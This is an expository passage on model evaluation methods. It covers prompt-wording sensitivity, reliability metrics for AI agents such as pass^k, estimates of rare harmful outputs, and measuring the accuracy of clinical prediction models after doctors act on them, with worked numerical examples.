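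Rewordings generated by strict rules are the least likely to change a prompt's meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar of prompt formats by hand. It can change "Passage:" to "PASSAGE -" or number the options with Roman numerals, but it never replaces words. This practically guarantees that the meaning stays the same, though it leaves out most of the ways people rephrase things.

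Free-form paraphrases need checking. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, then reviewed and revised every one by hand. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the paraphrases for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and they describe only an automatic clean-up that removes formatting errors and very short texts.

Two of their published examples show what can go wrong. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording asks directly about Paris, which makes the question easier. In the other example, a customer wants to book a flight with "3 checked bags", but one rewording mentions only "a few bags" and then "three total". An agent that books three cabin bags has followed the reworded request but would fail the test. (This rewording comes from a setting that the main results don't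 use.)

Paraphrases that accidentally change the correct answer lower a worst-case score far more than an average. Suppose 2% of paraphrases do this, and a model answers every question correctly as worded. Its measured average accuracy is 98%. If each question has ten paraphrases, its worst-case accuracy is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, even though the model has made no errors. Edits that change the correct answer on purpose are a different kind of test.

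### Prompt formats

Sclar and colleagues tested models from 2023, including several versions of Llama 2, on 53 tasks. For each task they sampled ten prompt formats and measured the spread, the model's accuracy in its best format minus its accuracy in its worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over a larger sample of formats. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions didn't eliminate the spread.

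Part of a typical spread between the best and worst formats may be chance. With 1,000 questions per task, ten equally good formats would differ by up to about five points if their errors were independent, and probably by less in practice because every format uses the same questions. But chance can't explain spreads of 70 points, and on a fifth of the tasks every Llama 2 setting had a spread of at least 15 points.

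The format could also change which model won. When one of the two Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time. Comparing models in one arbitrary format can therefore give the wrong winner.

### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao and colleagues measured the worst case for each request separately, which is closer to worst-case neighbourhood accuracy. Their score is a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with its own and estimates the chance that the model's is better, so 50 means the two are equally good. These are the results for four of the seven models, using the original wording and ten paraphrases:

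| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |

Gemma has the best average score, and Llama has the best worst-case score. Mistral beats ChatGPT on the original wording and on average but does slightly worse on the worst wording.

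Evaluators have to run every version of a request to find the worst wording. The three Llama models all had the same worst wording for only about 2% of requests. When the researchers showed ChatGPT the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would help it give a better answer, it chose correctly 51% of the time.

They also have to report how many versions they ran, because adding a version can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the average minimum over different numbers of wordings was:

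| Wordings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 9.4 |

Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough because the curve is levelling off, but the eleventh wording still lowered the score by more than half a point, or about 6%. This model's score of 9.4 is for eleven wordings, so we can't compare it with another model's score for five.

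The minimum would fall even if wording made no difference, as long as the model's answers varied between runs. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all eleven only 31% of the time. To find out how much the wording contributes, evaluators can run one wording eleven times and compare the two minimums.

### Errors in the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. Many tests compare the probabilities a model gives to "A", "B" and so on, or search its answer for an exact phrase. These tests give no credit for a right answer in an unexpected form.

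Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 2025, with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions. They scored the answers by the usual rules, where these existed, and also by asking another language model whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Across four openly available models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 under the usual rules to 0.92 with the judge.

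The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.50. Mathematics problems left little room for improvement because the usual rules already recognised equivalent formulas. The judge can also add variation. Gemini's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points with Gemini as the judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o-mini.

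This is good evidence that a large spread doesn't always mean the model failed to understand the question. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, so the objection applies to their results too. However, if another program has to read the model's answer, an answer in the wrong form is a real failure.

A stable average doesn't show worst-case accuracy either. People checked answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. A model was either right every time or wrong every time on only 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 86% on ARC-Challenge. Gemma 2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about 90%, but it can't have been right under all 12 templates on more than 86% of the sampled questions. The changes in its answers mostly cancelled out in the average.

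### Agents under repeated and altered conditions

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks:

- **GAIA** has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The agent's final answer must match the correct one.
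- **τ-bench** simulates customer service, here for an airline. The agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions, with the models' random sampling turned off where possible. They also ran five rewordings of each task, written to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. In another test, each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault such as a timeout or server error. They also changed the tools' interfaces, for instance by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

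They calculated twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety from these runs. Predictability is about whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers the rules an agent breaks and the harm that could result. Their overall reliability score averages the first three categories and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

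Outcome consistency measures whether the agent gets the same result each time. If p̂ₜ is its success rate on task t over the five runs, and there are T tasks, then

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency on the task | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. An agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average, not zero, because five random runs sometimes turn out alike. An earlier version of the formula scored every task with mixed results as zero. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online results page, explains the correction.

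Prompt robustness compares accuracy on the reworded tasks with accuracy on the originals:

R_prompt = min(Acc_reworded / Acc_original, 1).

The scores for faults and changed interfaces have the same form.

### Reliability and accuracy

The main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the tracker's 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Agents often chose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled faults and changed interfaces well. Rewording prompts caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can start an agent on an entirely different search. Prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

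Two OpenAI models released about four months apart illustrate the pattern. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Prompt robustness rose from 0.872 to 1.000, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. With 26 tasks, a single task that went from three successes to five would raise the consistency score by 0.037, which is more than the difference between the two models.

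Reliability has risen slowly partly because of how the metrics work. An agent that fails a task on every run gets full marks for outcome consistency on that task, so the least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, ranks fifth of 15 on this metric. According to Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 20.0% accuracy scores 0.72, while one with 74.7% accuracy scores 0.64. Many agents' robustness was also close to its maximum from the start, leaving little room for improvement.

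Reliability still improves less than accuracy if we measure how far the agents fall short of a perfect score, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw scores. Between the worst and best figures on the tracker, the share of failed tasks drops from 83% to 20%, a reduction of 76%, while the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, a reduction of 58%.

The robustness scores are also ratios of averages, so they don't measure an agent's worst-case performance. GPT-5.5's prompt robustness of 1.000 means it did at least as well overall on the reworded tasks as on the originals. It could still have failed some tasks in one wording and others in another. A high ratio also doesn't make an agent the better choice, just as a small drop in accuracy doesn't make an image classifier the better choice. The tracker's agent with 50.3% accuracy has a higher prompt robustness (0.96) than the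 one with 80.0% accuracy (0.90).

The fault test may be milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the test program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). With faults on 20% of calls, the agent would see an error on about 2% of all calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle a tool that keeps failing.

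Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used only two benchmarks and one software framework for each, and a different framework could change the results. A language model judged the safety violations. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and turning off random sampling may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The researchers also had to block three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the benchmark.

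In *New Paper*, an article on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they might be wrong about the future. Agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if the linear trend continued, but they doubt the trend will continue because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Success on every run

For somebody who needs an agent to work every time, a metric called pass^k (read "pass hat k") is easier to interpret than outcome consistency. Shunyu Yao and co-authors introduced it with τ-bench in 2024. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If pₜ is the agent's chance of success on task t and runs are independent,

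pass^k = (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ.

Here are three agents with the same average accuracy of 90%. The first has a 90% chance of solving each task. The second always solves the same half of the tasks and has an 80% chance of solving each of the rest. The third always solves the same 90% of the tasks and never solves the others.

| Runs (k) | 90% on every task | Half at 100%, half at 80% | Always or never |
|---|---|---|---|
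| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 70% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 58% | 90% |

The first and third agents are the extremes, because for a given average accuracy a, pass^k must lie between aᵏ and a. With an average accuracy of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from about 43% to 90%.

Evaluators can't estimate pass^k well by raising the observed success rate to the power k. Suppose an agent succeeds on four of five runs. The square of 0.8 is 64%, but of the ten possible pairs of runs, only six contain two successes, which gives 60%. Counting the groups of k runs in this way gives the right answer on average. If there are c successes in n runs, the estimate for the task is

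C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. It requires at least k runs, so the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues made are too few to estimate pass^8 without further assumptions.

The same arithmetic applies if we replace the k repeated runs with k wordings of a request. Then pass^k becomes worst-case accuracy over a random sample of k wordings, which is another reason to state how many wordings a study used.

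Pass^k isn't always the right measure. If a million customers each ask for one thing once, each of the three agents in the table will fail about 100,000 of them. If somebody can check the result and try again, the first agent is the best, because it will almost certainly succeed within a few attempts, while the third will never solve its remaining tasks. The third is better for a company that wants to automate a fixed set of jobs, because the company can find out which ones fail and give those to a person.

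In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that average accuracy measures what a system can do but not whether it will do it dependably, so they recommend reporting success on all of k runs. They add that such evidence holds only for the exact system tested, so some tests may need to be rerun if the prompt, the model or a tool changes.

### Estimating rare failures

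Repeated runs can't easily detect very rare failures. A behaviour that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but it will occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests. Two lines of research try to estimate such probabilities from much smaller samples.

Erik Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that some requests are much more likely than others to cause a failure. For each request in a test, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how high p will go among far more requests:

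1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p.
2. Take the requests with the highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of requests above each score.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the share 1/n, which gives the approximate highest score to expect among n requests.

Suppose the highest score among 1,000 test requests is −1, where p is about 6.6%, and the share of requests above a given score falls tenfold for every 0.5 rise in the score. Among 100,000 requests in actual use, the highest score should then be about 0, where p is about 37%. The test would therefore greatly understate the risk of the riskiest request in actual use.

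The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. It is an approximation, and it assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests the model receives in use. People who deliberately search for harmful requests would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had sampled, and most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Developers can use forecasts this accurate as a warning of serious risk, but not to certify that a failure rate is below a strict limit.

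In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often very small language models would choose a particular next word, given inputs from distributions they could describe exactly. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers measured them with about four billion samples, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model.

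The more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution Q that makes the rare output more common. To correct for the change, each input x that produces the output counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. Suppose an output occurs once in a million inputs, and Q makes each input that causes it 10,000 times as likely. About 10 of 1,000 samples will then produce the output. Each counts as 1/10,000, so the estimated probability is (10 × 1/10,000)/1,000, or one in a million.

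The other approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the values that would produce the rare output. It doesn't need to find an example of that output, but it was less accurate. Both approaches did better than simple random sampling, which usually finds no cases and so gives an estimate of zero.

Importance sampling will also usually give too low an estimate if one kind of input causes the failure and the search for a good Q never finds it. Both approaches need a precise description of the input distribution, which nobody has for the requests that people send to a chatbot.

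## Accuracy after someone acts on the world being predicted

Many models predict something that hasn't happened yet, such as whether a patient will die, and people can change the right answer by acting. If a doctor chooses a treatment because of a model's prediction, and the treatment changes the patient's chance of dying, the model has helped to determine the outcome it was predicting. By contrast, a classifier's prediction doesn't change whether a photograph shows a leopard.

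### Seeing and doing

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model that predicts the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, based on the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a risk of 11%. Changing only her medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%, but this doesn't mean she should stop taking the medication. The prediction probably drops because doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of disease and which the model leaves out.

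As an invented example, suppose half of a population has such a history. The drug cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, from 20% to 16% for people with the history and from 5% to 4% for the rest. Of the people with the history, 80% take the drug, compared with 20% of the others.

| | Risk among those who happen to do so | Risk if everybody did so |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 13.6% | 10% |
| Don't take it | 8% | 12.5% |

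The first column describes what we see, and the second what would happen if someone acted. Write T = 1 for taking the drug and Y = 1 for getting the disease. The risk among people who happen to take it is P(Y = 1 | T = 1), and the risk if everybody took it is P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)). The "do" means that somebody sets T, whatever would otherwise have determined it. If Z is the patient's history, and nothing else affects both the prescription and the disease, then

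P(Y = 1 | do(T = t)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | T = t, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

The formula weights each kind of patient by their share of the whole population, not their share of the people who take the drug.

A policy π is a rule that says which treatment a patient with characteristics x receives. Post-intervention accuracy under that policy is

Acc_π(f) = Pr[f(X) = Y, given do(T = π(X))].

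Ordinary test accuracy is the special case where π is whatever doctors were doing when the hospital collected its records. For models that output a risk instead of an answer, we can replace accuracy with the AUC or with calibration, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurs.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes how a simpler method that produced readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

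The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk to below average. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* gives this only as the doctors' probable explanation and adds that people with asthma may also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner.

Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model calibrated on records of patients who received that care gives them a risk of 5%. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a risk below 10%, 200 of every 1,000 asthma patients will die instead of 50, and the model's prediction will be 15 percentage points too low. If we convert the risk to a yes-or-no prediction, the model predicts that these patients will survive, and its accuracy on them falls from 95% to 80%.

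More test data from the same hospital, or from another that treats asthma the same way, would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in that data would also have received intensive care. The records show how likely patients are to survive with usual hospital care, while the hospital wants to know how likely they are to survive at home. According to *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), the original researchers explicitly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients.

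The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but they couldn't tell what similar errors the networks had learned. Caruana and his co-authors later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on data on 14,199 patients from the same project. It had the highest AUC of the five methods they compared (0.857), but it too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

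With a readable model, an expert can delete the asthma rule or reverse it. If other patients have a risk of 10%, deleting the rule raises the prediction for asthma patients from 5% to about 10%, but their risk at home is 20%. If hospitals admitted every asthma patient, that risk can't be estimated from the records, because they include no asthma patients who stayed home.

The same mistake is common in newer models. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on heart-lung machines. All 58 used data only from patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a subtler version of the problem. Its developers ignored statins that people started taking during the ten years of follow-up, so a person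 may seem at low risk because similar people later took the drug.

### Accuracy under a policy, accuracy in use, and benefit

Evaluators can ask three questions about a model like this. π₀ is the old policy, and π_f is the policy that results when doctors use model f.

- **Accuracy under a fixed policy** is Acc_π(f) for a policy that doesn't depend on the model, such as "admit everybody" or "treat everybody at home".
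- **Accuracy in use** is Acc_π_f(f). The model's predictions now affect the outcomes that evaluators use to judge them.
- **Benefit** is the difference in outcomes between the two policies, for example the death rate under π₀ minus the death rate under π_f. The model's accuracy doesn't appear in this formula at all.

The answers can conflict. Suppose a second pneumonia model correctly predicts that 20% of asthma patients would die if treated at home. Doctors admit them, and only 5% die. The model is accurate under the policy "treat everybody at home" and using it helps patients, but its predictions look 15 percentage points too high compared with the observed death rate.

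A prediction is performative if it influences its own outcome, a term that comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and co-authors. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes that paper as a study of repeated updating, in which developers deploy a model, collect new data and retrain. Perdomo and co-authors studied when predictive performance stabilizes or reaches its best value.

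Repeated retraining may never converge. The first pneumonia model predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients, so the hospital sends them home and 20% die. Developers retrain on these outcomes, and the new model predicts 20%. The hospital starts admitting asthma patients again, 5% die, and the next model predicts 5%.

If doctors respond more gradually, the predictions can settle at a level that leads to avoidable deaths. Suppose the share of asthma patients they admit is five times the predicted risk of death, so they admit 25% of them when the predicted risk is 5% and all of them when it is 20%. After enough rounds of retraining, the model predicts a risk of 11.4%, doctors admit 57% of asthma patients, and 11.4% of all asthma patients die. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but more than twice as many patients die as when the hospital admitted all of them.

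### Harmful models that stay accurate

Acting on a model's predictions can also cause harm by making them come true. Van Amsterdam and co-authors give a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so the model predicts short survival for patients who have them, and the hospital stops treating these patients. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy helped.

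This version uses invented figures and assumes equal numbers of patients with each kind of tumour. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival for patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everybody treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy of "slow survives, fast dies" | 65% | 75% |
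| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rises by ten points because more of the patients the model predicted would die now die. Anyone who monitored only accuracy or the AUC would think the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting, where doctors previously treated everybody or nobody and the model divides patients into two groups. They also simulated many such cases. Harmful models with a rising AUC appeared at ordinary treatment effects, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. Their results show how to interpret a change in the AUC after hospitals start using a model:

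| Whom doctors treat because of the model | Policy before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good prospects | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good prospects | Treat everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

A falling AUC can be a sign that treatment is working. If doctors start giving an effective preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the model will seem to separate high-risk from low-risk people less well. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would lose a useful tool. The table is at best a rough guide for real hospitals, which rarely treat everybody or nobody, and where the mix of patients and other treatments may change at the same time.

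Checking calibration does detect the radiotherapy problem, since the model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. But a model also loses calibration when it helps, as with the asthma patients whose predicted risk of 20% led doctors to save most of them. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and co-authors prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. (The pneumonia model that settled at 11.4% doesn't contradict this, because its predictions didn't match the original records.) A loss of calibration can therefore mean that the model changed outcomes, but we can't tell from it whether patients are better off.

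To measure how using the model affects patients' outcomes, the researchers recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other things may have changed in the meantime.

### Measuring accuracy with a randomised trial

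Trials can also measure a model's accuracy under a fixed policy. Suppose a hospital phones patients after they go home, to prevent them from having to return, and wants to know how well a model predicts readmission *without* the calls. It could stop the calls for a while, but then it would have to find other work for the team that makes them. In a randomised trial, the hospital calls only some patients:

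1. Assign each patient at random to receive a call or not.
2. Run the model on all patients when they leave hospital.
3. Measure its accuracy or AUC on the patients who didn't receive a call.

These patients form the control group, which represents all the patients in the trial because it was chosen at random. To measure accuracy under "call everybody", evaluators use the treated group. For a policy that calls only some patients, they can use the patients whose random assignment matches the policy, provided each patient was equally likely to be assigned to either group.

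The drawback is that evaluators discard much of the data from an expensive trial. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2026) look for a way to use both groups. Simply averaging the two groups' AUCs gives a biased estimate because the calls change who returns to hospital.

For example, suppose a model divides patients into equal halves with readmission risks of 40% and 10%, and calls reduce the higher risk to 20% without changing the lower one. The model's AUC is 0.70 in the control group and 0.60 in the treated group, for an average of 0.65. A second model scores 0.67 and 0.65, so it ranks higher with an average of 0.66, even though the first is better at predicting readmission without calls. The first model's average is lower because it identifies the patients whom the calls help most.

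Chen and his co-authors derive the size of this bias and propose a correction, nuisance parameter weighting. It estimates how each patient in the treated arm would have fared without the call:

1. Train one model to predict each patient's risk without a call, and use the trial to estimate how much a call changes that risk.
2. Count each treated patient partly as a readmission and partly as a non-readmission, according to the predicted risk. A patient with a risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a readmission and 0.7 of a non-readmission. Calculate the AUC with these weights.
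3. Calculate a second AUC by correcting the observed outcomes instead. If a call lowers a patient's risk by 10 points and the patient stayed out of hospital, they count as 0.1 of a readmission and 0.9 of a non-readmission.
4. Average these two AUCs, then combine the result with the AUC from the control group, weighting each group by its share of the patients.

The researchers tested the method on a real trial of 1,518 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, which wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than its existing risk score. For an 80% chance of detecting the newer model's advantage, they needed over 1,000 patients (423 of them controls) using the control group alone, nearly 500 with naive averaging, and about 200 with their own method.

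Adding the treated arm multiplies the sample by only about 2.4, so the extra patients alone don't explain that fivefold saving. The rest probably comes from replacing noisy yes-or-no outcomes with predicted risks, which can be wrong, especially when they come from the same 200 patients. The method is unbiased only if the estimates of risk and treatment effect are unbiased.

A second test provides stronger evidence that the method picks the right model. The test used laboratory results showing whether each patient's urinary infection resists each of two antibiotics, so the researchers knew both possible outcomes for every patient. They simulated trials with up to 1,000 patients. Compared with using the control group alone, their method ranked 31 models more accurately, while naive averaging ranked them less accurately.

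### Weighting ordinary records

Most hospitals have no trial to use, only records of patients whom doctors chose to treat or not. Evaluators can still estimate accuracy under a policy by weighting each patient by the inverse of their probability of receiving the treatment they got. Suppose we want a model's accuracy if nobody received a drug, and have records of 500 mild and 500 severe cases:

| | Share treated | Untreated patients | Model right on the untreated | Weight |
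|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 400 | 360 (90%) | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| Severe | 80% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 1/0.2 = 5 |

If we simply score the model on the 500 untreated patients, its accuracy is 420/500, or 84%. But most of them are mild cases. Each untreated severe patient has to stand in for five severe patients, so the weighted estimate is (360 × 1.25 + 60 × 5)/1,000 = 75%. That is the right answer for a population with equal numbers of mild and severe cases. For any policy π, the estimate is

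Acc_π(f) ≈ (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] / Pr(Tᵢ | zᵢ), summed over patients whose treatment matched the policy.

The bracket is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and zᵢ stands for everything recorded about patient i that affected both treatment and outcome.

The weighted estimate is reliable only if there are **no unmeasured common causes** of the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half of the severe patients are frail, which doctors can see but don't record. Doctors treat 96% of the frail patients and 64% of the others. If no one were treated, the model would be right for 40% of the frail patients and 80% of the others, or 60% of severe cases overall, as before. But the 100 untreated severe patients include only 10 frail ones, and the model is right for 76 of the 100. The weighted estimate rises to 83%, eight points too high. Evaluators can't detect this error from the records, so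 they have to ask doctors how they choose treatments, or calculate how strong a hidden cause would need to be to change the conclusion.

Adding every available variable isn't safe, because some are consequences of the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of over 17 million British adults in which current smokers seemed less likely to die of COVID-19. The study had adjusted for lung disease, which smoking causes, and this probably hid part of smoking's harm. The researchers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to protect vulnerable people.

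The method also requires that every kind of patient could have received either treatment. If doctors treat all severe cases, there are no untreated ones to weight, so we can't estimate from the records how the model would do on severe cases left untreated. Its overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 45% to 95%. If doctors treat 99% of severe cases, the five untreated patients each have a weight of 100, so changing whether the model is right about one of them moves the estimate by ten points.

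This second assumption often fails because of the models themselves. Chen and colleagues point out that hospitals often assign help by a fixed threshold, such as a risk score above 10, so no patient above the threshold goes without help. Evaluators can compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who are otherwise similar, but they learn little about patients far from it.

Finally, weighting the old records works only if one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome. If a hospital has ten intensive care beds, admitting every asthma patient may leave none for anybody else, and the weighted records won't show this.

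### Treatment that continues over time

Weighting becomes more complicated when patients can start or stop treatment at any time. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, adapt it to predictions such as "the risk of dying within three years if this patient never receives a transplant":

1. Follow each patient until they depart from the strategy, here by receiving a transplant, and ignore everything that happens to them afterwards.
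2. At each visit, estimate the probability that a patient with the same history would have kept to the strategy.
3. Weight the remaining patients by the inverse of the product of these probabilities. A patient with an 80% chance of remaining untransplanted at one visit and a 50% chance at the next has a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5.
4. Compare the predictions with the weighted outcomes.

In simulations where the assumptions held, the method recovered the model's true performance. Scoring the model only on patients who happened to follow the strategy did not, and sometimes made a useful model look worse than predicting the average risk for everyone. When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated the assumptions, the weighted estimates were also wrong, but they were closer to the truth than the simpler estimates in 58 of 64 comparisons.

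They then applied it to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver. The models predicted that, on average, 54.1% would die or become too ill for a transplant within three years if they never received one, compared with 11.7% after a transplant. The researchers measured how well the models ranked patients using the c-index, the probability that, of two patients, the one who dies or deteriorates sooner had the higher predicted risk. It was 0.749 without a transplant and 0.561 with one, which is not much better than guessing. The models could therefore help identify who most needs a liver, but not who would do best with it. Standard test accuracy would hide this difference because it mixes the two groups.

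### Sepsis predictions before treatment begins

Treatment can also make a model look more accurate by telling it what doctors already suspect. Epic, a US company that makes software for medical records, sells a model that warns of sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested its first version on 77,582 hospital stays. They took the highest score the model gave each patient before a chosen cutoff:

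| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids and certain blood tests. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these signs appeared before the patient met the criteria. An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, so the model apparently gave doctors little warning they didn't already have.

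Part of the drop may come from the scoring method. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, giving them many more chances to receive a high score. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that other organisations had found better patient outcomes with the model. The drop and the better outcomes could both be real, since a warning might help by prompting a busy doctor to act on an existing suspicion.

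The updated version does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria, and only slightly lower, 0.80 to 0.90, for predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also reports little or no drop for predictions made before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, although under one definition the AUC fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate test.

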